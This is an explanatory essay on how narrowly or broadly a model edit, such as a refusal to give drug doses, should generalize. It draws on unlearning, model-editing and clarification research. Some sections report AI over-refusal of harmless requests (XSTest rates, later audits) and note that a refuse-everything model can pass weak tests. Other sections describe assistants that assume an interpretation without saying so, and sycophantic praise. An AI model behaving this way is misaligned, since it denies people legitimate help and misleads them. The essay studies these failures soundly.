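# Who decides how far a behavior edit specified by a few examples should generalize

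## What a few examples leave open

A large language model learns its behavior from enormous amounts of text, and then from further training in which its developer favors some replies over others. Because that training is expensive, a developer who dislikes something a finished model does seldom starts over. Instead, the developer makes a behavior edit, which is a deliberate change to what the model does or knows that doesn't involve retraining it from scratch.

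Developers often specify a behavior edit by collecting a few cases of the unwanted behavior (the edit examples) and applying a technique that changes what the model does on them. But they mostly care about future inputs. The intended scope of an edit is the set of inputs on which the developer wants the behavior to change, and the same few examples can fit many different scopes.

### Twelve transcripts and 32 scopes

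Take a company that runs a general-purpose assistant. A reviewer there finds twelve transcripts in which the assistant told members of the public how much of a prescription drug to take, and the company wants this to stop. From now on the assistant should decline to give the amount and send the person to a pharmacist or doctor. Reading through the twelve, the reviewer notices that they share five features:

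1. The person asking is a member of the public who states no clinical role.
2. The drug is prescription-only.
3. The patient is human.
4. The request is for a specific amount.
5. The conversation is in English.

Which of these matter? Suppose a scope is just a list of required features, so that an input falls inside the scope if it has everything on the list. Each of the five features is either on the list or off it, which makes 2⁵ = 32 possible lists. And since every transcript has all five features, all twelve fall inside the scope whichever list the company picks. The longest list means "exactly these conditions". The empty list covers every input there is. (An assistant that declines to answer anything has, after all, stopped giving out doses.)

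Hardly anyone wants the empty list. But a reasonable person could want any of these:

- All five features. The company's lawyers have looked at one kind of conversation and would rather not touch anything else.
- Everything except English. A wrong dose does the same harm to someone who asked in Spanish.
- Prescription drug, human patient, specific amount. Now doctors and nurses lose the answer too, on the grounds that the assistant can't check whether someone who claims to be a nurse is one.
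- Member of the public, human patient, specific amount. This adds drugs that anyone can buy off the shelf, and too much paracetamol can destroy a liver.
- Member of the public, prescription drug, specific amount. This adds pets, including the dog whose owner is working from the bathroom cabinet.
- Member of the public, prescription drug, human patient. The assistant stops discussing prescription drugs with the public at all, side effects and interactions included.

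The count of 32 is also far too low. It includes only scopes that list required features joined by "and", with no exceptions and no "or". Five yes-or-no features sort inputs into 32 kinds, and the twelve transcripts all belong to one kind. A scope with exceptions can include or exclude each of the other 31 kinds separately, so 2³¹ scopes, a little over two billion, fit the transcripts. The transcripts may also share features that the reviewer didn't notice. Perhaps all twelve patients were adults, or all twelve people asked politely. Each extra shared feature doubles the number of scopes, even counting only those that use "and".

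### Making the edit, and missing

Unlearning is a family of methods that remove the influence of data, a piece of knowledge or a behavior from a trained model. The developer supplies a forget set (here, the twelve transcripts) and usually a retain set, which is data on which the model's behavior should not change. One common method reverses the training updates on the forget set, making those replies less likely, while training normally on the retain set. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two goals of unlearning. Data deletion, which the paper calls "untraining", aims for the model that would have resulted without the listed examples, while concept removal aims for the model that would have resulted without any instance of what those examples represent. The company wants concept removal, but Triantafillou and colleagues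 note that for this goal a forget set with only some of the instances "doesn't uniquely specify" the behavior.

A steering vector changes a model's behavior while it runs, without changing its weights. At each layer, a language model represents its input as long lists of numbers (activations), and the developer adds the steering vector to these numbers to push behavior in one direction. To get the vector, the company could run the model on the twelve transcripts with their original replies, run it again with replies that decline, average the activations in each case, and subtract one average from the other.

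Targeted fine-tuning is further training on a small, narrow dataset. For each of the twelve questions, the company writes a new reply that declines to give the amount and trains the model to produce it.

Whichever technique the company uses, the edit can miss the intended scope in two directions. Suppose the company chose the second scope in the list above, which covers requests from the public, in any language, for a specific amount of a prescription drug for a human patient. Underreach is a failure to change behavior on an input inside that scope, such as still giving a dose to a member of the public who asks in Spanish. Overreach is a change on an input outside it, such as refusing a nurse. If the company had meant to include clinicians, the same refusal would be a success, so no one can tell an overreaching edit from a good one by looking at the model alone.

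Both errors are common in edits that look successful. In *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrected facts in a model that answers questions about images. They kept only the edits that worked on the original request, then tested each one on rewordings and altered images that it should cover, and on unrelated inputs that it should leave alone. Of these edits, 62.2% applied where they should and nowhere else, 28.6% failed to cover inputs they should have, 7.2% affected inputs they should have left alone, and 2.0% did both.

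These shares depend on the researchers' pass marks, which were 0.8 on the variants and 0.95 on a measure of how little the unrelated answers had shifted. The unrelated inputs were also an easy test. A nurse's question about a dose is a near case, meaning an input that resembles the edit examples and lies close to the boundary, and the 7.2% figure can't be used to estimate how often an edit goes wrong on such inputs.

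### Why more of the same does not help

More transcripts can rule out some of the 32 scopes only if at least one transcript lacks one of the five features. If the reviewer finds a thousand more that all have the same five features, all 32 scopes still fit.

In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) formalize this point for edits that change a fact. Here p is the distribution of text in the edit request, and P is the edited model's distribution. The fit is perfect when KL[p ‖ P], a standard measure of mismatch between two distributions, equals zero. If the edit request doesn't contain a question z, then p(z) = 0, so whatever the model does after z adds nothing to the mismatch. The model could answer z correctly or with nonsense and still fit perfectly. Infinitely many models fit the edit, and they can contradict each other on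 z.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a general form of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives a version in which a gemologist has examined many emeralds before some time t, and all of them were green. A thing is "grue" if it is examined before t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. These observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but the two hypotheses imply different colors for the first emerald examined after t. Examining more emeralds before t would not help the gemologist choose between them, because each green one would also support both equally.

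The obvious objection is that "grue" is contrived, because its definition includes a date. Goodman replied that someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green". His own solution was entrenchment: we should prefer "green" because people have used it in many past predictions and have hardly ever used "grue". This is slightly disappointing, because the choice then depends on the history of whoever is generalizing and not on the emeralds.

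In machine learning, the tiebreaker is called an inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to prefer one generalization over others that fit the examples equally well. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates it with a curve that has to pass through points lying on a straight line. A polynomial with many terms can pass through all of them while swinging wildly in between. With an added penalty that grows with the order of each term, the fit is the straight line. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias because the penalty disfavors the other curves without ruling them out, and argues that combining a flexible model with a preference for simple solutions is a good general approach to learning.

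It is a good recipe for new inputs of the same kind. Wilson gives a bound on how far a learned rule h can do worse on new data than on its n training examples:

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ√[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n]

Here R̂(h) is the average error on the examples, R(h) is the expected error, P(h) is the weight that the prior preference gives to h, Δ is the range of possible errors and δ is the chance that the bound fails. More examples shrink the second term. But "expected error" means error on inputs from the same source as the examples, and every input from that source has all five features. All 32 scopes have zero error on both sides of the inequality. Nor does a taste for simplicity obviously favor the company, since "decline everything" is about the simplest rule of the lot. (What counts as simple inside a network with billions of weights is harder to say, and models do sometimes pick generalizations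 that nobody saw coming.)

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed how much this matters in ordinary practice. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Their simplest case is a textbook epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data can reveal only that difference. A β of 1.3 with a D of 1 gives growth of 0.3 a day, and so does a β of 0.31 with a D of 100. In the model, the first epidemic peaks with about 3% of the population infected at once and the second with about 86%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model, the forecast depended on the value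 of D at which the fitting procedure happened to start. Epidemiologists avoid the problem by using knowledge beyond the case counts, such as how long patients stay infectious.

A standard test doesn't catch this, because its data come from the same source as the training data. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from people's genes, each using a different selection from groups of near-duplicate genetic variants. The models scored about the same on British test data, but their scores varied widely on people from outside that group, and a model's rank on one test only weakly predicted its rank on the other (a correlation of 0.135). Likewise, if the company held back three of its twelve transcripts as a test, all 32 scopes would pass.

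The company also can't count on inconsistent results to reveal that the examples were ambiguous. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested coding models on incomplete task descriptions. On 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark, all ten attempts produced programs that behaved identically, even though the description allowed more than one reading. The study used prompts rather than edits, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that repeating an edit and getting the same result wouldn't show that the examples had determined how far the edit should generalize.

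### Where the gap gets filled

An edited model responds to every input, so something always determines the behavior that the examples leave open. In practice, this happens in five places.

Whoever picked the twelve transcripts decided much of the edit's scope by picking them. If the reviewer had also searched the Spanish logs and found one transcript there, English would no longer be a shared feature and 16 simple scopes would remain. Contrast cases, where the behavior should stay as it is, also reduce the number. How many examples are enough is an open question. Triantafillou and colleagues ask how large a forget set must be relative to all instances of a behavior, and how much the answer depends on the method and on how representative the examples are.

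How far an edit generalizes also depends on the retain set, the data on which the model's behavior is meant to stay the same. A retain set of recipes and Python code protects cooking and programming, but it doesn't specifically protect answers to nurses' questions. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* that such checks encode choices about what counts as useful and which trade-offs are acceptable. An engineer who uses a standard dataset just because it is available still makes those choices.

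The training method can also have a large, unintended effect on how far an edit generalizes. Ye and colleagues studied MEMIT, a method for changing facts that ties each change to the model's internal representation of the fact's subject. If a developer uses it to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, they mean "when someone asks where the Eiffel Tower is, answer Rome", but the same update also fits "whenever the Eiffel Tower comes up, answer Rome". Across three models, the new answer prevailed in 70% to 75% of cases on questions that shared only the subject with the edit, and in 18% to 21% on questions that shared only the relation (such as where another landmark is). This pattern was an unintended result of a design decision about where in the network to write the change.

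The model's earlier training also limits where an edit can spread. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on the identifiers of some terms from a standard catalogue of gene functions, then tested 379 terms that were not in the training data. The learning carried over to 5.8% of them, mostly terms whose identifiers the model could already sometimes produce before fine-tuning. General ability matters too, so the same edit may spread further in a later model. Ye and colleagues found that old editing methods, long known for failing to generalize, often generalized well in the latest chat models, which can reason from a changed fact to its consequences.

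Finally, the test set determines what the company learns about the edit, and so which version it ships. Yoon and colleagues observe that many evaluations of unlearning count a model as having forgotten if it fails to give the reference answers to a chosen set of questions. A model that refuses every question does very well on such evaluations. If the company tests its assistant only on requests like the original twelve, an assistant that refuses all medical questions will get a perfect score.

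## Stating the intended scope of a change

Choosing among the 32 scopes takes the least work if it is done before anyone edits the model. The way to choose is to write a scope statement, which lists cases inside the intended scope, cases outside it and cases still undecided.

A scope statement first specifies the new behavior, because "stop giving doses" could mean declining, changing the subject or pretending not to know. It then lists inputs where the new behavior must appear, chosen to look unlike the edit examples, followed by near cases where the model must behave as before, chosen to look as much like the edit examples as possible. Next, it sets out the consequences, meaning whatever else has to change for the edit to achieve anything. Finally, it lists as undecided any cases the people involved can't agree on.

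Suppose the company still wants the scope from before: requests from the public, in any language, for a specific amount of a prescription drug for a human patient. Its statement might look like this:

1. New behavior: the assistant says that it won't give the amount, sends the person to a pharmacist or doctor, and answers the rest of the message as usual.
2. This applies when
   - a man asks in Spanish how many of his blood pressure tablets to take;
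   - a mother asks how much of a prescription antibiotic to give her four-year-old;
   - someone asks "is two enough?" about a sleeping pill, since a yes would give the dose away.
3. It does not apply when
   - a nurse asks for the usual adult dose of that antibiotic;
   - someone asks how much paracetamol to take for a headache;
   - a dog's owner asks how much of a prescription drug to give the dog;
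   - a patient asks about the side effects of blood pressure tablets.
4. Consequences: the assistant also stops calculating the amount from a patient's weight, stops putting it in tables, and stops offering it unasked at the end of an answer about side effects.
5. Undecided:
   - a woman with no clinical training who gives her father his pills every day;
   - a nurse who asks about the nurse's own prescription;
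   - someone who pastes in a pharmacy label and asks what it means.

Somebody at the company will object to the dog on the list. The list is partly meant to draw out such objections, since people who would accept the phrase "human patient" without thinking about it will notice the dog. The list also limits which techniques the company can use. The model can only answer a nurse if it still contains the information, so the company can't use an edit that erases dosing knowledge altogether.

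### From a statement to a classifier

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) formalized the idea of an edit's scope in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*. They write z for a description of the edit, such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson", and S(z) for its scope, the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit changes. In this example, S(z) contains rewordings of the question as well as "Boris Johnson is the PM of where?"

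They single out hard cases on both sides of the boundary. One of their edits reclassifies a warship, the USS Lawrence, as a Gearing-class destroyer. A hard in-scope input takes some reasoning to connect with the edit, such as asking whether the Lawrence is a Paulding-class destroyer (the answer is now "false"). A hard out-of-scope input seems to fall within the edit's scope but doesn't, such as asking for the class of the USS Sumner.

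Nobody can write out all of S(z), so Mitchell and colleagues use two samplers. I(z) produces inputs inside the scope, with their new answers, and O(z) produces inputs on which the model's behavior should not change. They use samplers because the correct scope "may be unknown or ambiguous", which means that whoever builds I and O sets the scope.

One of their datasets has edits like "Topic: vaccines. Sentiment: positive", which should make a chatbot speak well of the topic. For each edit, O(z) contains the prompts about every other topic in a list of nearly 16,000. If the list included both "vaccines" and "flu shots", an edit about vaccines would have to leave the chatbot's opinion of flu shots unchanged. This rule is convenient for building a dataset, but someone who wanted a chatbot to stop disparaging vaccines would presumably want a different rule.

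Their editor, SERAC, doesn't touch the original model. It keeps the edit descriptions in a memory and uses a small network, the scope classifier, to estimate the probability g(z, x) that a new input x falls within the scope of a stored edit z. If the highest score among the stored edits is at least 0.5, a second small model answers, taking that edit into account. Otherwise the original model answers. To train the classifier, Mitchell and colleagues minimize

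ℓ = −E[log g(z, x_in) + log(1 − g(z, x_out))]

where x_in comes from I(z), x_out comes from O(z), and E is the average over edits and samples. The loss is low when the classifier gives scores near 1 to inputs from I and near 0 to inputs from O. Confident mistakes are expensive: a score of 0.9 on an in-scope input adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a score of 0.1 adds about 2.3.

On a question-answering test that included hard cases, the classifier was right about 98.5% of the easy in-scope inputs but only 85.5% of the hard ones. For out-of-scope inputs, the figures were 99.6% and 96.7%. The second model answered 98.7% of the hard in-scope questions correctly, so the main difficulty was working out where the edit applied rather than how to answer. On a fact-checking task, the classifier's accuracy on hard out-of-scope inputs fell to 70.6%. All of these figures measure agreement with I and O,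 not the quality of I and O themselves.

The 0.5 threshold is also a choice, because it treats overreach and underreach as equally bad. Suppose the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities and the company thinks giving a dose to a member of the public is nine times as bad as refusing a nurse. At a score of p, leaving the behavior alone has an expected harm of 9p and changing it has an expected harm of 1 − p, so the company should apply the edit whenever p is above 0.1.

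### Five cases settle 32 scopes

The near cases in a scope statement do more than illustrate it. Take an input that has four of the five features from the twelve transcripts and lacks the fifth, and have someone at the company label it "change" or "leave alone". If the label is "change", the missing feature can't be on the list of requirements. If the label is "leave alone", it must be. Half of the remaining scopes go either way, and five such cases leave exactly one:

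| Contrast case | Feature it lacks | Company's label | Scopes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse asks for the dose | Member of the public | Leave alone | 16 |
| The drug is paracetamol | Prescription-only | Leave alone | 8 |
| The patient is a dog | Human patient | Leave alone | 4 |
| The question is about side effects | Specific amount | Leave alone | 2 |
| The conversation is in Spanish | English | Change | 1 |

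Contrast cases that lack several features at once are usually less useful. If a nurse asks for the dose in Spanish and the label is "leave alone", the reason could be the nurse, the Spanish or both, and 24 of the 32 scopes remain. A member of the public who asks in English for help with Python lacks three of the features, and a "leave alone" there leaves 28. More Python questions like this one would not rule out any more scopes, which is why a large retain set can do so little to determine the boundary of an edit.

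The idea goes back at least to 1970, when Patrick Winston, in his doctoral thesis at MIT, taught a program what an arch is from examples of block structures, including "near misses" that failed to be arches for a single reason. If two uprights with a block across the top form an arch, and the same blocks with the uprights pushed together don't, then the gap matters. Tom Mitchell (a different Mitchell) put this in general terms in *Generalization as Search* (1982). The learner keeps track of every generalization that still fits the examples, and the best example to ask about next is one that half of those generalizations would include.

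Five cases are enough only if the intended scope is a list of required features with no exceptions. If exceptions are allowed, there are about two billion possible scopes, and five labels still leave 2²⁶, or about 67 million. No company will label enough cases to narrow these down to one, but it can label a few extra combinations where it suspects an exception. Suppose it labels the nurse "leave alone" and the nurse who writes in Spanish "change", because the assistant's Spanish answers have been unreliable. No list of required features fits both labels, so the company has learned that it needs an exception or a better list.

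A language model can draft the cases. In *RLVF* (2024), Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues had GPT-4 turn one sentence of feedback into prompts where the feedback should apply and prompts where it should not. If GPT-4 also sorts the prompts into those two groups, it determines the scope of the change.

### Where the examples came from

More transcripts with the same five features can't rule out any of the 32 scopes, but they can change the relative likelihood of the scopes if the person interpreting them knows how the transcripts were chosen.

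Suppose an engineer receives three examples and is considering two scopes. The narrow one covers 100 situations, the broad one covers those 100 and 900 more, and all three examples fall in the narrow one. If the sender drew them at random from the scope they had in mind, any particular example had a 1 in 100 chance of coming up under the narrow scope and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the broad one. For three examples the probabilities are

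(1/100)³ = 1/1,000,000 and (1/1,000)³ = 1/1,000,000,000

so the examples favor the narrow scope by 1,000 to 1. If the engineer had started out thinking the broad scope ten times as likely, the odds would now be 100 to 1 for the narrow one. In general, the probability of n random examples from a scope of size |S| is 1/|S|ⁿ, which is why the advantage of smaller scopes grows so quickly. Twelve examples would favor the narrow scope by a trillion to one.

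But if the three examples are the complaints that happened to arrive, and the same complaints would have arrived whichever scope the sender had in mind, then they are equally probable under both scopes and favor neither. The same would be true of a thousand such complaints. Psychologists call this assumption weak sampling, as opposed to strong sampling, which assumes the examples were drawn from within the intended scope.

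The twelve transcripts are all in English. If half of all dosing conversations were in other languages, a random draw from a scope that ignores language would produce twelve English transcripts about once in 4,096 tries, so the engineer would have good reason to think that English mattered to whoever sent them. But if the reviewer reads only English and searched only the English logs, the engineer would have no such reason. The transcripts are identical in both cases, and an ordinary fine-tuning run has no other input that would distinguish them. The scope statement should therefore also record who collected the examples, which logs they searched, what they searched for and what they threw away.

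### What else should change

A change to one fact usually makes other facts wrong. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits to test whether edited models change those facts too. One of their examples is an edit that gives the musician Prince a fictitious sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. They sort the results that should follow into six kinds:

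- Logical implications change. Being a sibling is mutual, so Nicholas now has Prince as a sibling.
- Facts about the new sibling carry over, so the professions of Prince's siblings now include Nicholas's.
- Questions that reach Prince indirectly change as well, such as one about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records.
- The edit holds under other names, including Prince Roger Nelson.
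- Existing siblings stay, so Tyka Nelson is still one of them.
- Unrelated facts about Prince stay. His mother is the same person as before.

To turn these into tests, Cohen and colleagues wrote rules by hand. For each of 54 relations, they listed the other relations that depend on it. The list for "mother", for example, includes siblings, aunts and uncles. Under the benchmark, an edit should leave any relation that isn't on the list unchanged.

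The rules are harder to write than they look. One of the paper's examples is a rule that gives a person the same mother as their sibling. Under that rule, giving Prince a new sibling could change his mother, even though the paper also uses his mother as an example of something that shouldn't change. Both answers are defensible, since half-siblings can have different mothers, but whoever writes the test has to pick one. Other consequences are only probable. Cohen and colleagues point out that changing Lionel Messi's team might also change his country of residence, though a footballer could in principle live in one country and play in another.

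They then tested three methods that edit a model's weights, counting only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%. Edits nearly always carried over to other names for the same subject, but accuracy on logical implications, which *ChainEdit* (2025) calls the most challenging category, varied widely. With one method on one model, it was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. Putting "Imagine that…" and the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked better. The models were GPT-2 and others of its era. Ye and colleagues found that more recent models are better at reasoning from a changed fact.

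Even with better models, someone still has to write the rules. Cohen and colleagues only checked facts within two steps of the edit, and they admit that they see no clear way for a program to determine which facts an edit should change and which it should leave alone.

The scope of a behavior edit is harder to state, because logic gives so little help. Declining to state a dose implies declining to multiply a dose per kilogram by a patient's weight only because the company wants to keep people from getting the amount from the assistant. A scope statement therefore needs to include the edit's purpose, in a form that someone can apply to a new case. The company might ask of any reply, "Could the reader work out the amount from this?" An explanation of a pasted pharmacy label fails that test, even though the amount came from the patient's own doctor, which is a good reason to leave that case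 undecided until someone has thought about it.

### Asking the person who wants the edit

The person who wants the edit can often answer a question that the examples leave open, but it is hard to choose which questions to ask. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) have a language model generate several solutions that fit an ambiguous request, then several questions, and pick the question expected to reduce uncertainty most. They prove that if the candidate solutions are equally likely, the best yes-or-no question splits them in half. For the 32 scopes, a question about the nurse yields one bit of information, a question about the nurse writing in Spanish yields 0.81 bits, and a question about Python yields 0.54.

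Asking the user which of 32 scopes they mean would yield all five bits of information at once, but Kobalczyk and colleagues advise against such questions because the user would have to examine every option. They also deliberately treat the candidates as equally likely, since a model's estimate of what people usually want may not match what this user wants.

Other researchers have applied the same principle to particular tasks. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) generates several database queries that fit a request, finds the choices on which they differ, such as which column to use, asks about the most informative one, and discards the queries that don't match the answer. The closest example to a scope statement comes from image search. In *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026), a user supplies a picture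 and describes a change to it, and the system asks questions such as "should the background stay the same?" Someone who asks for a behavior edit has usually thought far more about what should change than what should stay the same, so questions about what should stay the same are probably more useful.

A question can be informative without being useful, however. The question about Spanish halves the 32 scopes, but the answer makes no difference if the company only offers its assistant in English. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) propose asking only when the expected improvement from the answer outweighs the burden of asking. Suppose a wrong guess about nurses would cause 100 hours of rework, and a question would take two hours of a manager's time. If the engineer is 70% sure of the answer, guessing leads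 to 30 hours of rework on average, so it's worth asking. If the engineer is 99% sure, the average is one hour, so it's not worth asking.

On a test of planning household tasks, with a language model playing the user, this method satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The method also avoided asking when users could easily correct a mistake afterwards. That exception rarely helps with a drug-dosing edit, because someone may take the wrong dose before the mistake is corrected.

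Without a method like this, models tend to guess. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models often recognize that a question is ambiguous but rarely ask about it. *ClarEval* (2026) reports that coding assistants' most common failure in single-turn tasks is to assume the most likely interpretation without saying so, such as deleting every row with a missing value when asked to "clean up" the data. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased. Models can also ask unnecessary questions. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) catalogues assistants that ask for confirmation of things they have already inferred correctly, or reopen a settled question in different words.

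OpenAI's rules for its own models, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, suggest that on minor points a model should state its assumption and let the user correct it. This approach also suits scope statements well. An engineer can write "applies in all languages" and send the draft around, and anyone who disagrees can strike it out.

All of these methods assume that the user has an answer. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that people may answer wrongly or say "I don't know", but they treat such replies as random noise and leave that noise out of the model for simplicity. This is reasonable for a coding task. But if a manager doesn't know whether the woman who looks after her father should get an answer, or two managers disagree about it, the problem isn't random noise, and a more informative question wouldn't resolve it.

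## Value judgments inside concept boundaries

Two managers can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the assistant should answer the woman who looks after her father. If it declines, she has to ring a pharmacist whenever she's unsure, but if it answers, some other caregiver's father may get the wrong dose. Wherever the company puts the boundary, someone will be worse off, and choosing who that should be is a value judgment. This can be easy to miss because requests for behavior edits usually just name a topic and sound like technical instructions.

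### Bombs, Stephen King and a painter's style

Yoon and colleagues give the example of making a model forget how to help with bomb-making. The developer must decide whether to block only step-by-step instructions for weapons or the relevant chemistry too. If the boundary is narrow, an attacker may be able to piece together the rest from ordinary chemistry answers and hurt people with a bomb. If it's broad, the model becomes less useful to students who want to know why some compounds are unstable and to farmers who want to store fertilizer safely. The developer has to weigh a small loss to many people against a small chance of a terrible loss to a few, and knowledge of chemistry can't settle how to do that.

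Another of their examples is "forget Stephen King", which could cover facts about his life, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of things derived from them, such as film adaptations. It helps to ask who wants the edit. A publisher worried about copyright would care about long quotations and could leave King's date of birth alone. If King asked on grounds of privacy, his home address would have to go and the plot of *Carrie* could stay. An edit that removed everything would satisfy both of them, at the expense of a film student who wants to know why King disliked Kubrick's version of *The Shining*. (Yoon and colleagues think such goals are matters of policy, which is one reason they would rather not call this work "unlearning".)

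Image models raise the same problem. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) showed that a developer can fine-tune an image generator to stop imitating an artist, given only the name of the style. But the name doesn't determine what belongs to the style. An illustrator might be known for dragons in golden light. If the edit only affects prompts with the illustrator's name, people can describe the dragons and the light instead, and the illustrator keeps losing commissions. If the edit removes the look itself, the model can no longer produce it for anyone else who paints dragons in golden light, including whoever the illustrator learned it from. US copyright law protects particular works rather than styles, so it doesn't determine this boundary. With faces, *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization*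 (Ahmed, Ahsan and Zaheer, 2026) suggests that a developer may even want the edit to spread to people who look alike, to keep the model from reconstructing the forgotten face.

### Requests that only look harmful

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest* to measure over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests. They wrote 250 questions that they considered clearly safe but that shared words with dangerous ones, such as where to buy a can of coke. They also wrote 200 unsafe questions by changing the safe ones as little as possible, so a question about killing a Python process became one about killing a person. Meta's Llama 2, with its original safety instructions, refused 38% of the safe questions outright and another 21.6% in part. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. A model from the French company Mistral, without safety instructions, fully refused only 0.8% of the safe questions,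 but it also fully refused only 23.5% of the unsafe ones.

Hardly anyone would defend the refusal about the coke, but other items are less clear. *XSTest* counts requests for a fictional character's private details as safe, and GPT-4 fully refused 52% of them. Röttger and colleagues grant that OpenAI may want this much caution about privacy even if it means refusing some safe requests. They also say it may be worth refusing someone who asks how to stage a massacre for a TV show, since otherwise anyone could get instructions by claiming to write for television. Whether that refusal is a mistake depends on whether stopping people who lie about their purpose justifies refusing honest screenwriters.

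They add that exaggerated safety "does not obviously cause harm itself". That's right for questions about soft drinks but much less convincing for medical questions, where someone who gets no answer may guess.

More recent audits found the same problem. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%, with almost no correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests (−0.032). *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found a similarly weak relationship across 72 models (−0.099). So a model that refuses many harmless requests isn't necessarily safer. But making a particular model less cautious could still make it comply with more harmful requests, since the models in these comparisons differ in many ways besides how cautious their developers made them.

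All these rates also depend on who decided that the requests were harmless. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), a language model writes the test questions. It is instructed to write "genuinely benign" questions that contain sensitive terms, and to avoid explanations such as "for my thesis". A refusal counts as an error, so unless a person checks the questions, what the model generates as "benign" sets the boundary.

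### Words that describe and judge at once

Requests for behavior edits often use words like "toxic", "sycophantic" and "harmful". Philosophers call the concepts behind such words thick, a term Bernard Williams popularized in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Thick concepts both describe and evaluate, unlike "written in Spanish", which only describes, or a thin concept such as "wrong", which evaluates but describes very little.

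A developer can count how often a model agrees with its users, but agreement is sycophantic only if it is excessive or comes at the expense of the truth. If someone shows the assistant their first poem, and the assistant praises the one good line without mentioning the others, some people would call that sycophantic and others would call it good teaching, even though they agree about what the assistant wrote.

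A developer may not be able to avoid the problem by writing down only the descriptive part. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that the descriptive part could be separated from the value judgment. John McDowell argued in 1981 that it often can't, because the things people call cruel may have nothing in common that an outsider could recognize without understanding what those people care about. If McDowell is right, a list of descriptive features for "toxic" will keep going wrong on new inputs, however long the list gets. A model trained on many people's labels might do better, because it can learn what they care about along with the features, but its classifications would then depend heavily on whose labels it was trained on.

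In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 short posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five merely contained swearing. The participants also answered questions about their own beliefs.

The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts. The correlation was −0.574, so the scale accounts for about a third of the variation in the ratings. People who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm found the same posts more racist (0.528). People with more traditional values found the swearing more offensive (0.252). For the posts in African American English, the correlations were below 0.1.

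In a second study, which was closer to how developers collect labels, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. The relationship with racist beliefs appeared again, and this time conservative participants also rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for opinions and didn't define "toxic". Detailed instructions would probably have reduced the disagreement, but mostly because whoever wrote them would have made the judgment instead of the raters.

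These judgments may carry over into software. Sap and colleagues compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who scored low (0.17), though the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.056).

*PluriHarms* (2026) extends the question from offensive posts to requests people might make of an AI. Its researchers asked 100 people to rate the harm of 150 prompts, collecting 15,000 ratings. Prompts about imminent risks and tangible harms got higher ratings, and traits such as education and past experience of toxic behavior helped explain who disagreed with whom. The researchers chose prompts likely to divide people, so the results can't show how often people disagree about ordinary requests. But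 they suggest that averaging the ratings would lose information, because much of the disagreement follows a pattern.

### Cases nobody had in mind

People who share the same values can still find that a word doesn't settle a case. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this open texture in a 1945 paper. Suppose something that looks and behaves like a cat grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after it dies. Ordinary usage doesn't settle whether it is still a cat, because nobody has ever needed to decide. Open texture differs from vagueness. A vague word like "heap" already has borderline cases, while "cat" works well until something strange turns up, and no definition can rule out every strange thing in advance.

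The best-known example comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who in 1958 imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it's less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where whoever applies the rule has to make a choice that can't be settled by logic alone. Lon Fuller replied the same year with a harder case, in which veterans want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it's doubtful that the rule was meant to keep it out. If Fuller is right, even the core depends on the rule's purpose.

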